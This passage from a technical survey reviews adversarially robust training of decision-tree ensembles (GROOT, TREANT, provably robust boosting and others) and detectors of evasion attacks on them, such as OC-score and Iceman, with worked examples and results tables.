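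*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, a different group, 2019) replaced the four cases with a pass through the movable examples. The algorithm places each one in turn on whichever side makes the score worse. In the example above, this ends with five malicious examples on each side, which is the true worst case. The pass gave a better answer than the four-case rule 93% of the time on average. Across four datasets, fooling the resulting boosted ensembles took changes 1.25 times as large, and fooling the random forests took changes 1.7 times as large. However, the work at each threshold grows with the number of movable examples, which GROOT's formula avoids.

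### Pricing the attacker's changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues mainly aimed to describe attackers more realistically. Registering a new domain name costs a spammer less than renting a new server, and a malware author can add a redundant library more easily than remove a useful one. The researchers therefore ask the defender to rate the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating limits the change to a percentage of the feature's maximum value, and lower ratings allow larger changes.

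The result is a lopsided box around each example, much like GROOT's. The method also accepts conditions. In one illustration, the feature can't change in benign examples, can only increase in malicious examples that the model scores above 0.9, and can change by 10% in either direction in other malicious examples.

The researchers tested this on detecting malicious links on Twitter. They trained 19 models under four families of cost assumptions, then used an exact search to find the lowest-cost way to evade each one. Evading the best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading one trained the ordinary way. Training with costs could also give higher accuracy, and flag fewer benign links as malicious, than the four-case rule, which uses a uniform budget. Allowing the attacker wider ranges in training usually lowered accuracy and raised false alarms, but did not reliably make the model harder to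 evade. The costs are the researchers' own judgements, and the simulated attacker in the test was assigned similar ones, so the 10.6 would shrink if real attackers could easily make a change that the researchers rated as costly.

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker with rules. Each rule has a condition, a permitted change and the amount of a fixed budget that the change uses. The attacker can apply rules in any order until the budget runs out. In the paper's wine-quality data, for instance, an attacker can raise the alcohol level by 0.5 percentage points if it is below 11%, which uses 20 units of the budget. Because every change draws on the same budget, the rules can express a limit on the total alteration, which GROOT's boxes can't.

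TREANT also treats the leaf values as part of the problem. If a split has leaf values a and b, and ℓ measures the error on an example with true value y, the loss under attack is

Σ ℓ(a, y) over examples fixed on the left + Σ ℓ(b, y) over examples fixed on the right + Σ max{ℓ(a, y), ℓ(b, y)} over movable examples.

Each movable example contributes its error at whichever leaf is worse for the defender. For the usual error measures, the total error is convex in the leaf values a and b, so a standard numerical optimiser can find the best values without listing the attacker's combinations of moves.

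A split that is good when chosen can become bad as the tree grows. Calzavara and colleagues show this with squared error and seven examples whose true values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split puts the first three on the left and the rest on the right, but the attacker can move the example with value 0 to the right.

| Tree | Left leaf | Right leaf or leaves | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
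| Ordinary first split | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| TREANT's first split | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Right side split again, no constraint | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right side split again, with constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

In TREANT's first split, the attacker moves the 0 to the right, where the error is larger. Splitting the right side again then groups the 0 with one of the 2s, in a leaf whose best value would normally be their average, 1. With that value, the 0 has an error of 1 in the new leaf but 2.25 where it started, so the attacker no longer moves it. The total error rises to 3.75, making the larger tree worse than the smaller one.

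TREANT prevents this with a property called attack invariance. After each split, it adds a constraint that the attacker's chosen side must remain at least as damaging as the other, and it applies this constraint to later splits. In the example, the new leaf must then be at least 1.5, and the loss falls to 3. GROOT and the four-case rule lack this safeguard. Running the optimiser for every candidate split adds to TREANT's long training times.

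### Changing the objective

All these rules either treat each tree on its own or evaluate a new boosted tree by the attacker's moves at one split. Andriushchenko and Hein's provably robust boosting instead measures the attacker's effect on the whole sum of leaf values. It can calculate this effect exactly for stumps, which are trees with a single split. All the stumps that test the same feature add up to a step function of that feature alone, so the strongest attack sets each feature separately to its worst permitted value.

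Deeper trees can split on several features, so Andriushchenko and Hein use a bound. They find the worst leaf value the attacker can reach in each tree and add these values up. Take the two small trees over feature A from the start of the report, with an input at A = 3.4 and a budget of 1. The worst reachable value is −1 in the first tree, for A below 3, and −4 in the second, for A of at least 4, so the bound is −5. No input produces that sum, because A can't be in both ranges, and the true worst case is −3. The bound can be lower than the true worst case but never higher, so if it still gives the correct label, no attack within the budget can succeed.

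Training adds each new tree to reduce the loss that this calculation gives for the ensemble so far. Each tree can therefore make up for weaknesses in earlier ones, which GROOT's trees can't do because they are grown separately. The extra calculation is why training took hours on the image tests.

Guo and colleagues introduced FPRDT in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (2022). It changes the objective for single trees to the number of training examples that an attacker can make the tree misclassify, instead of an impurity score like GROOT's. This count is much closer to what a test of adversarial accuracy measures. Both criteria prefer split B in GROOT's worked example, but they can disagree in other cases. Training time still grows only as n log n, and Guo and colleagues also built a boosted version from these trees.

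### Solving for the whole tree, or only its labels

Growing a tree one split at a time can miss the best tree, whichever score is used to choose the splits. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2022) use a solver to optimise the whole tree at once. This normally involves two nested problems, because the defender wants the tree that minimises the damage from an attacker who maximises it. For a single tree with two possible labels, the attacker's inner problem disappears, because an example counts as an error if the attacker can move it to any leaf with the wrong label.

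The solver's variables record which feature and threshold each node uses, which label each leaf gives, and whether each training example can go left, right or both ways at each node. If an example can follow every branch on the path to a leaf with the wrong label, a constraint marks it as an error. The solver then minimises the number of errors. Given enough time, it finds the best tree of a fixed depth and proves that it is optimal.

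The solver took too long for all but small trees. It proved its answer optimal for trees two levels deep on six datasets. The most accurate version started from a GROOT tree and improved it, though greedy trees this small are usually already close to optimal. The comparison doesn't directly apply to deep trees or forests.

The same paper gives a limit on what any proactive defence can achieve. Suppose that a benign and a malicious example lie 0.15 apart and an attacker can move either by 0.1. The attacker can then move both to the same point. Any label a model gives that point is wrong for one of them, so no model can be robust on both. Vos and Verwer identify every such pair and find the largest set of pairs that share no example. Any model makes at least one error under attack on each pair in this set. They used this limit to choose sensible attack budgets for their experiments, since even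 the best possible model performs badly if the budget is large enough.

Their relabelling method, from the same year, applies similar reasoning to an existing tree, changing only the leaf labels. Two training examples from different classes conflict if an attacker can send both to the same leaf, because one label can't suit both. If one benign example conflicts with two malicious ones, the best choice is to give up the benign example and label the shared leaves malicious. Over a whole tree, the method finds the smallest set of examples to give up and labels the leaves to suit the rest. This takes far less time than searching for a new tree, because choosing the labels is easy once the splits are fixed, but it can't correct bad splits.

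### How far protection carries over

A hardened model may resist only the attack its designer had in mind. The clearest case is adversarial boosting, which made models easier to evade with small changes to many features. Kantchelian and colleagues saw this under all three of their other measures, L1, L2 and L-infinity. This finding is firmer than the gain in robustness, since an existing attack is enough to show that a model is weak.

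Chen and colleagues suggest that the order of training is the cause. Attacks from later rounds are used to train only the later trees, while the fragile first trees stay in the ensemble. This may be part of the explanation, but the model did well against few-pixel attacks even with those first trees. Another possibility is that spreading its decision over many pixels helps a model resist large changes to a few of them, but gives an attacker who can make small changes to all of them more thresholds to cross.

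Training against L-infinity attacks carried over much better. The figures below, from Chen and colleagues, give the average size of the smallest successful attack on a single tree, first for an ordinary tree and then for one trained against L-infinity attacks. Features are scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.173 → 0.463 | 0.270 → 0.534 | 0.209 → 0.504 |
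| Diabetes | 0.060 → 0.203 | 0.075 → 0.204 | 0.065 → 0.204 |
| Ionosphere | 0.096 → 0.358 | 0.127 → 0.358 | 0.106 → 0.358 |

Geometry explains some of this, because no change has an L1 or L2 size smaller than its L-infinity size. A model that resists every L-infinity change up to ε therefore also resists every L1 and L2 change up to ε. Resistance to large changes in 28 pixels does not guarantee resistance to small changes in all 784. The smallest attacks on the robust ionosphere tree have the same average size under all three measures, which can happen only if they each change a single feature. For trees this small, the choice of measure makes little difference to the attack. Still, Chen and colleagues also report gains under L1 and L2 for boosted ensembles, including on the 2s and 6s, where adversarial boosting had failed.

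The ranking of defences also changes with the attacker. Calzavara and colleagues tested TREANT forests, adversarial boosting and boosted trees using the four-case rule against their own rule-based attackers. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With the largest attack budgets in both training and testing, TREANT scored 0.887 on census data, 0.801 on wine and 0.744 on credit defaults. Adversarial boosting scored 0.793, 0.732 and 0.622. The four-case rule scored 0.528, 0.544 and 0.613, which is close to guessing on the census and wine data.

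Calzavara and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the four cases and the lack of attack invariance. They also trained adversarial boosting on a stronger attack than the original one, which may have helped it. In L-infinity tests, however, the four-case rule has produced forests nearly as robust as GROOT's. A defender can't safely choose a method from rankings based on a different attacker.

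TREANT also had a practical advantage that its rivals lacked. Even when Calzavara and colleagues trained it for a much weaker attacker than the one they tested against, it did almost as well as with the right attack budget.

### Robustness for the training time

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran a broader comparison under L-infinity attacks. They trained eight kinds of ensemble on six datasets, seven times each, and tuned every method for both clean and adversarial accuracy. They also tuned the training budget, which earlier studies usually set equal to the test budget. The table shows median results for two of the datasets, a collection of card payments and a small set of radar readings.

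| Ensemble | Fraud: clean, adversarial | Fraud: training | Ionosphere: clean, adversarial | Ionosphere: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77%, 10% | 0.3 s | 92%, 83% | 0.15 s |
| Ordinary boosting | 76%, 3% | 2.2 s | 85%, 80% | 0.19 s |
| GROOT forest | 77%, 76% | 2.5 s | 94%, 92% | 0.53 s |
| Four-case forest | 76%, 73% | 2.2 s | 94%, 88% | 0.28 s |
| Four-case boosting | 74%, 41% | 3.1 s | 91%, 80% | 0.29 s |
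| Provably robust boosting | 78%, 78% | 47 min | 92%, 90% | 36 s |
| TREANT forest | did not finish | – | 91%, 88% | 48 min |

GROOT forests and four-case forests gave the most robustness for their training time. Provably robust boosting matched or slightly beat them on most datasets but took far longer to train. These times leave out tuning, which can take up most of the total time. To tune the models, Gerlach and colleagues had to check the robustness of every candidate, and for the two fast kinds of forest, checking took 10 to 100 times as long as training.

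On the other three tabular datasets where attacks did little damage (wine, German credit and census income), an ordinary forest tuned for robustness came within two percentage points of the best robust method, so it makes sense to try a tuned forest first.

The fraud figures need some care. Gerlach and colleagues chose each test budget so that attacks would overturn about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions. The ordinary forest in the table lost almost nine-tenths of them, so it must have been far more fragile than the forests used to set the budget. They also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class, and suspect that some of the ordinary boosted models did this. Provably robust boosting had the same clean and adversarial accuracy on the fraud data, which could mean either that it mostly predicted the larger class or that it was truly robust.

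### Retraining on attacks, ten years on

Adding attacks to the training data remains attractive because it works with standard software. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) used Square Attack, the random search that had exposed XGBoost's weakness, to alter training examples by up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. They added enough altered examples to enlarge the training set by a quarter, then retrained each model once. Adversarial boosting, by contrast, generates new attacks for every tree.

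The results varied widely. On phishing links, XGBoost's accuracy under Square Attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3, rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. On network traffic, a random forest's average rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy at the full budget was still only 7%. XGBoost's average rose by 0.075 on the same traffic, and it also improved against two attacks not used in its training.

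The random forest on phishing links got worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think that training at the full budget was too aggressive for a model that was already fairly robust, and they recommend a smaller budget in such cases. The drop may partly be noise, since elsewhere in the paper they report 0.793, not 0.769, for the same kind of forest before retraining, a difference half as large as the drop. None of their attacks was an exact search or designed for trees, so the retrained models may be weaker than these scores suggest.

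*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) studies the detection of malicious Python packages, a field where tree-based models are common. The attacker changes real programs rather than rows of numbers. It encodes suspicious web addresses and commands, renames functions, inserts useless code and rewrites calls in equivalent forms, while keeping the package harmful. A search program combines these changes over several rounds to lower the detector's confidence, and it got past several existing detectors 87.42% of the time.

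Training on such packages made their own detector 2.5 times as robust to the same tricks. They then ran it, alongside a version without this training, on 122,398 packages uploaded over 80 days to PyPI, the public Python repository. The hardened detector found six more obfuscated malicious packages, an increase of 10%, but the version without the training found two more malicious packages that were not obfuscated. These counts are small but come from real uploads, and they suggest a modest gain in detecting obfuscated malware and a smaller loss in detecting other malware. The 2.5-fold improvement was measured on attacks like those in the training set, so it probably overstates the gain against new tricks.

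### Making training attacks cheaper

All retraining needs attacks to train on, and good ones are slow to find. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the exact search can take up to an hour for a single example. Even at one minute each, the roughly 11 million attacks in the adversarial boosting experiment would have taken more than 20 years of computing. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote a fast approximate attack. The slow search is also one reason others changed the splitting rule to account for the attacker instead.

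*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli et al., 2024) speeds up the search for adversarial examples. Previous methods attacked every example from scratch, even though attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same small set of features, whichever example they start from. The new method first attacks a limited number of examples in the normal way to find which features keep changing. For the remaining examples, it lets only those features vary.

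Fixing the other features makes each problem much smaller. If an example's age can't change, every test on age has a known result, and the search can discard the branches the example can't reach. Any attack it finds in the reduced ensemble also works on the full one. If it finds none, an attack that changes one of the fixed features may still exist, so a defender who needs certainty has to run the full search. Missing a few attacks matters less when the search is used to generate training data.

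A defender who retrains repeatedly would probably need to identify the features again each time, because a model that has learned to resist changes to one set of features may become easier to evade by changing others.

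## How OC-score detects attacks from the leaves an input reaches

The defences in the last two sections change the ensemble, whereas OC-score only checks which leaves each input reaches. Devos and colleagues base it on the hypothesis that adversarial examples exploit unusual output configurations, that is, combinations of leaves that rarely or never occurred in training. The attacker's change is small, so the input's features still look much like those of ordinary data. But the attacker chooses the change carefully, and it sends the input to enough different leaves to produce an unusual combination.

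There are many such combinations to exploit. The XGBoost ensemble for about 20,600 California homes had only eight trees but 385,214 possible output configurations. With six trees there are 62,248 and with seven 173,826, so each extra tree more than doubles the number. Devos and colleagues tested OC-score on this dataset with an ensemble of 100 trees.

### Why an attack should stand out

Tree learning picks splits that separate the classes, so most leaves strongly favour one class. An input that the ensemble correctly labels positive will therefore mostly reach leaves that favour the positive class. An attacker usually changes only a few features to move the input to different leaves in enough trees to change the ensemble's label. Trees that don't test those features still send the input to the same leaves.

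Suppose a forest detects payment fraud from the amount, the time of day and the distance from the customer's home. A fraudster making an expensive purchase late at night and far away lowers the amount until it crosses a threshold in many of the trees. Those trees now send the payment to leaves typical of everyday purchases, while trees that test the time and distance still send it to leaves typical of fraud. If few payments in the training data reached this combination of leaves, the configuration is unusual, even though the new amount is ordinary.

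Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) tested part of this argument in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work. In each of five rounds, they made two altered versions of each of 100 correctly classified test examples, one with an attack and one with a random change that had the same L-infinity size and affected the same number of features. Overall, the attacks changed far more of the leaves an example reached than the random changes did. The difference was smaller on a dataset with only five features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

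As Devos and colleagues note, this is not surprising, because an attack can't flip the label without changing leaves. The test measured the distance between an altered input and its own original, but OC-score needs the altered input to be far from the training examples of its new predicted class, which is a stronger condition. An attack could change many leaves and still produce a configuration that is normal for the wrong class. Measuring how often that happens requires testing the detector itself.

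### The algorithm

The defender prepares OC-score once, after training the ensemble:

1. Run the training examples through the ensemble and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Record the output configuration of each one, as a list of leaf numbers with one number per tree.
3. Store these lists in two reference sets, one for each class.

When a new input x arrives, the system does the following:

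1. It runs the ensemble to get the predicted label ŷ and the output configuration o.
2. It compares o with every stored configuration for the class ŷ, counting the trees in which the leaves differ.
3. It takes the smallest of these counts as the OC-score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the label ŷ.

The count of differing leaves is called the Hamming distance, h. If R_ŷ is the reference set for the predicted class, the score is

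OC-score(x) = min { h(o, o′) : o′ ∈ R_ŷ }.

Here is an example with five trees. The reference set for the predicted class contains three configurations, and two new inputs arrive.

| Stored configuration | Distance from (1,4,2,3,7) | Distance from (1,8,9,3,7) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,4,2,3,5) | 1 | 3 |
| (1,4,2,6,5) | 2 | 4 |
| (2,4,1,3,5) | 3 | 4 |
| OC-score (smallest distance) | 1 | 3 |

The first input differs from its nearest match only in the fifth tree, so it scores 1. The second differs from its nearest match in the second, third and fifth trees, so it scores 3. With a threshold of 2, the system returns a label for the first input and flags the second. The leaf numbers are only names, so a mismatch between leaves 4 and 8 counts the same as one between leaves 4 and 5.

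The system searches only the reference set for the predicted class, because a search through both classes could give an attack a low score. When an attack changes a positive example's prediction to negative, many of its leaves stay the same, so the nearest configurations may well be those of other positive examples. Comparing the input only with correctly classified negative examples measures how well it fits its predicted label. The reference set also excludes misclassified training examples, because otherwise a new input that repeated one of the ensemble's old mistakes could score 0.

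OC-score needs no second model, and the comparison usually takes less than a millisecond. It works with any additive tree ensemble. Devos and colleagues expect it to extend to more than two classes and to numerical predictions, though they tested it only on two-class problems.

The distance is much older than its use for detecting attacks. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, measured the similarity of two examples by how often they reach the same leaf, and others have since used versions of this measure for clustering and for explaining predictions. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of boosted trees, points out that such measures record only whether two inputs share a leaf and discard the leaf values. OC-score has the same limitation. Replacing a leaf of value +0.8 with one of value −4 adds 1 to the distance, and so does replacing it with one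 of value +0.79, even though the second change barely affects the ensemble's output and the first affects it heavily. However, ignoring leaf values makes a score less likely to just repeat the ensemble's confidence, which an attacker can manipulate.

### What the theorem proves

Devos and colleagues also prove a theorem about average scores. It uses two definitions. The probability of an output configuration o is the chance that an ordinary input falls in its box. A configuration is *unlikely* if this probability is below some small number q. (The paper writes ε for q, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

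The second definition also takes in nearby configurations. Write N_w(o) for the region containing every input whose configuration differs from o in at most w leaves. An unlikely configuration u is *unusual* if, for every distance w and every configuration o that is not unlikely,

P(N_w(u)) ≤ P(N_w(o)).

In other words, ordinary inputs are no more common around u than around o, whatever the size of the neighbourhood. This extra condition is needed because a rare configuration might be only one leaf away from a very common one, and its OC-score would then usually be low.

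The theorem assumes that no two splits in the ensemble are identical and that adversarial examples have unusual configurations. Under these assumptions, inputs with unlikely configurations have a higher OC-score on average than other inputs, where the average is over both the inputs and the random choice of reference examples.

A simplified calculation shows why. Ignore the separation by class, and suppose that the reference set consists of n independent examples. The score of an input with configuration o is greater than w only if none of the n examples falls in N_w(o). The average score in an ensemble of M trees is the sum of these chances:

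average OC-score = Σ (1 − P(N_w(o)))ⁿ, for w from 0 to M − 1.

If the neighbourhoods of u are no more probable than those of o, every term is at least as large for u. The first term is strictly larger because N_0 is the configuration's own box, and u's box is less probable than o's. With 1,000 reference examples, the chance that none falls in a given box is about 0.004% if the box has probability 1%, and about 90% if it has probability 0.01%.

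The assumption about splits means that crossing one threshold changes the leaf in at most one tree. Real ensembles can easily break this assumption. For example, if several trees test the same yes-or-no feature, they all have to split it at the same place.

The assumption about attacks matters more, because OC-score depends on it. The theorem assumes that attacks use unusual configurations, so it can't show that they must. Its proof covers inputs drawn from the ordinary data that happen to land in unlikely boxes, whereas an attacker chooses where to land. If a wrongly labelled box within the budget has a configuration close to those of many training examples, the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that uses it.

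Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem only covers average scores. It doesn't give the size of the gap between the averages for normal and adversarial inputs, and if that gap is small, the two sets of scores would overlap heavily. A normal input in a rare box also gets a high score, for the same reason an attack does. The theorem makes the hypothesis more precise, but the case for OC-score is mainly empirical.

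### The detectors it had to beat

Devos and colleagues compared OC-score with four other detectors, each based on a different idea of what makes an adversarial example suspicious.

**Ambiguity** uses only the model's output to flag inputs with uncertain predictions. The score is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the predicted probability of the positive class. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

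**Local outlier factor** flags inputs that lie in sparser regions than their neighbours do. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed it in *LOF* in 2000 as a general way to find outliers. A point's local density is the inverse of its average distance to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, with an adjustment that smooths out very small distances. The outlier factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point, so it is close to 1 deep inside a cluster and higher for an isolated point.

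The comparison is local because clusters can differ in density. Breunig and colleagues give an example with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100 and a stray point just outside the tight one. The outlier factor can flag the stray point without also flagging points in the loose cluster. A rule that uses one distance for the whole dataset can't, because points in the loose cluster are further apart than the stray point is from its neighbours.

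**Isolation forest** is an ensemble of trees in which each split uses a random feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. Liu (2017) explains in *Anomaly detection using isolation* that anomalies are easy to isolate because they are few and different from other data. They tend to be isolated after a few splits, while a point in a dense region needs many more. The depth at which an input becomes isolated therefore indicates how normal it is.

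Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed **ML-LOO** for neural networks. It sets one feature at a time to a reference value, such as zero, and records how much the predicted probability changes. Yang and colleagues found that these changes vary more across features for adversarial images than for normal ones. Devos and colleagues used the standard deviation of the changes as the score.

This version of ML-LOO is weaker than the original because it uses only the ensemble's output. Yang and colleagues found that a score based only on a network's output fails on high-confidence attacks, so they also measured each feature's effect on neurons in the network's middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained. They then trained a small model on examples of attacks to combine the measurements. Zero is also a less natural reference value for tabular data than for images. In an image it can mean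 a black pixel, but after Devos and colleagues rescaled the features, it meant a feature's lowest value in the dataset, which might be the smallest income or the southernmost location.

### Results on boosted trees and random forests

The experiment used eight two-class datasets with 8 to 784 features. Devos and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, trained an ensemble on four and took test inputs from the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. Each test set had 2,000 normal inputs and 2,000 adversarial examples, 500 each from LT-attack, Veritas, Cube and the exact search of Kantchelian and colleagues. The reference set contained every correctly classified training example.

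The table gives the ROC AUC of each detector, with adversarial examples as the positive class. In each cell, the first figure is for XGBoost and the second is for a random forest.

| Dataset | OC-score | Ambiguity | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.37 |
| Electricity | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.48 |
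| Covtype | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.88 | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.49, 0.39 |
| Higgs | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.72, 0.58 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.56 | 0.62, 0.37 |
| Handwritten 2s and 4s | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.89, 0.93 |
| Pullovers and coats | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.74, 0.77 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.73, 0.51 |
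| Webspam | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.53, 0.59 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.93, 0.36 |

OC-score had the highest value in every row, ranging from 0.90 to 1.00 for XGBoost and from 0.91 to 1.00 for random forests. Its lead over ambiguity was sometimes small, as on webspam, but on covtype with XGBoost it was 0.24.

Isolation forest and local outlier factor mostly detected attacks poorly. They look for inputs with unusual features, and a small perturbation leaves the features close to those of a real example. This is fairly good evidence for the idea behind OC-score, because these attacks reach unusual leaves even when their features look ordinary. The comparison may have slightly disadvantaged local outlier factor, though. Devos and colleagues ran both detectors with default settings and trained local outlier factor on at most 20,000 examples because using all the data took hours.

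ML-LOO did well on the handwritten digits but scored below 0.4 on four datasets with random forests, worse than guessing. On those datasets, it tended to rank normal inputs as more suspicious than attacks. Reversing the ranking would raise its score on webspam from 0.36 to 0.64, but a defender would have to know in advance when to reverse it.

### Why confidence matters

The averages above mix low-confidence errors from LT-attack and the exact search with high-confidence errors from Veritas and Cube. The next table separates them, again giving ROC AUC averaged over the datasets, with XGBoost first and random forests second.

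| Detector | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Ambiguity | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.69, 0.78 |
| Isolation forest | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.60, 0.63 |
| ML-LOO | 0.80, 0.54 | 0.58, 0.45 |

Ambiguity detects low-confidence attacks better than OC-score does, because XGBoost rarely makes such low-confidence predictions on ordinary inputs. It is also a one-line formula that needs no reference set. But when an attack produces a high-confidence prediction of the wrong label, ambiguity falls to 0.63 on XGBoost, while OC-score reaches 0.97.

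In one of the 2022 experiments, ambiguity did worse than guessing. Devos and colleagues first found the closest adversarial example for each input, then used Veritas to generate attacks with a budget of up to two or five times the median size of the changes in those examples. On the five-feature dataset, the average ambiguity was 0.017 for normal inputs, 0.68 for the closest adversarial examples and 0.008 for those with the largest budget. These averages correspond to confidences of about 99.2%, 66% and 99.6%. With a large enough budget, the model's confidence was higher on average for its mistakes than for normal inputs, so ambiguity ranked the normal inputs as more suspicious.

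OC-score doesn't have this weakness because raising the confidence doesn't bring back the original leaves. The attacker usually has to replace even more of them, and larger perturbations did replace more leaves in the 2022 tests. This would explain why, with XGBoost, OC-score detected high-confidence attacks slightly better than low-confidence ones. With random forests it detected them slightly worse, so this can't be the full explanation. Perhaps an attack that replaces most of the leaves sometimes ends up resembling a genuine member of the wrong class. The differences are small compared with the variation in the results and may not mean much.

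Devos and colleagues also sorted the XGBoost test inputs by the model's confidence and measured how each detector's accuracy changed as confidence rose. Ambiguity did best on the least confident predictions and much worse in the middle of the range, where normal and adversarial inputs began to mix. It recovered only slightly at higher confidence. OC-score stayed accurate throughout. Local outlier factor improved on the most confident predictions, probably because some adversarial inputs there, especially those generated by Cube, were far enough from the training data to be ordinary outliers.

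OC-score was the only detector that worked well on all four attacks, which varied in both method and confidence. The attacks targeted only the ensemble, and none tried to keep the OC-score low, so the results don't cover an adaptive attacker.

### From a ranking to a decision

ROC AUC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a system in use also needs a threshold to decide about each input as it arrives. In the test that sorted inputs by confidence, Devos and colleagues flagged every input that scored above the detector's median. This was sensible because they knew exactly half of the test inputs were adversarial. A defender doesn't know what proportion of inputs are adversarial, and if attacks are rare, flagging half of all inputs would be useless.

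The 2022 paper comes closer to what a defender needs by plotting the share of adversarial examples each detector catches against coverage, the share of normal inputs that still get a prediction. OC-score caught more attacks than the other detectors at nearly every level of coverage. Devos and colleagues nevertheless list the threshold as a limitation, saying it may be difficult to set in practice and that how much detection is enough depends on the use.

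The defender can set a threshold by scoring ordinary inputs kept out of training and choosing a value that only a tolerable share of them exceeds. This controls the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs flagged as adversarial, provided that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. It doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch. Training examples are unsuitable for setting the threshold because every example in the reference set matches itself and scores 0. The score is a whole number between 0 and the number of trees, so a small ensemble offers only a few possible thresholds.

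A threshold that works on one ensemble may be far too high or too low for another. In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned OC-score for four datasets of network and vehicle traffic. The best thresholds were 1 and 1 for XGBoost models with 50 and 25 trees, and 13 and 10 for random forests with 50 and 25 trees. These thresholds ranged from 2% to 40% of the number of trees. They were chosen to maximise detection performance, which requires labelled examples of attacks. OC-score can run without such examples, but a defender who has none can't tune the threshold this way.

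## Other detectors and responses at prediction time

OC-score compares new inputs with examples the ensemble labelled correctly. Iceman, a detector that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani built in 2024, instead uses the ensemble's errors. It is designed for intrusion detection systems, which label network traffic as malicious or benign. Before deployment, Iceman searches near known examples for regions where the ensemble gives the wrong label. It then uses these regions to judge incoming traffic.

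Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had another reason to leave the ensemble unchanged. They say they compared tree ensembles before and after adversarial training and found them easier to evade afterwards, but they give no figures. Rajhans and Khawarev saw this in one of their retrained forests but not in most of their models.

### Iceman: collecting the ensemble's mistakes

Iceman relies on VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a program that checks whether an ensemble has some property throughout a region of inputs. Here the property is robustness to changes within a fixed budget for each feature. VoTE works out which labels the ensemble might give in the region. The region passes if the correct label is the only possibility and fails if that label is impossible. Otherwise, VoTE splits the region and checks the parts.

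In the earlier example of two small trees over feature A, a positive input at A = 3.4 with a budget of 1 gives a region from 2.4 to 4.4. This region contains both labels, so VoTE splits it. Values from 3 to just under 4 pass, and the rest fail. VoTE normally stops at the first failure, because one is enough to show that the ensemble isn't robust there. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani changed it to record each failed part, called a counterexample region, and continue until it has searched the whole region. Recording regions is far more practical than recording single inputs, since there are over a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1.

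Iceman runs this search around every correctly labelled example in the training and validation data. It keeps two collections, one covering changes that would get malicious examples labelled benign and the other covering changes that would make benign examples raise a false alarm.

Each counterexample region is a box, but Iceman doesn't store the boxes whole. It stores a separate list of intervals for each feature, and the score of an input x is

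score(x) = Σ wᵢ · 1(xᵢ ∈ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the list of intervals for feature i and 1(xᵢ ∈ rᵢ) is 1 if the input's value lies in one of them and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the feature's importance, measured by how much the ensemble's performance drops when the feature's values are in random order.

Splitting the boxes into separate intervals for each feature loses information. Suppose one box covers packet sizes from 2 to 3 and durations from 7 to 8, and another covers sizes from 5 to 6 and durations from 1 to 2. An input with size 2.5 and duration 1.5 matches an interval for both features, so it gets the highest possible score even though it lies in neither box. With enough training examples, the intervals could cover most of a feature's range, and the score would mean little. Small budgets help prevent this, and the Iceman tests used budgets of only 0.0001 to 0.005 on features scaled from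 0 to 1.

The paper is inconsistent about which scores are suspicious. It hypothesizes that adversarial examples lie in or near counterexample regions, calls the score a distance, and flags inputs that score below a threshold. But the formula adds weight for features inside the intervals, rather than outside them as a distance would, so an input in the middle of a counterexample region gets a high score.

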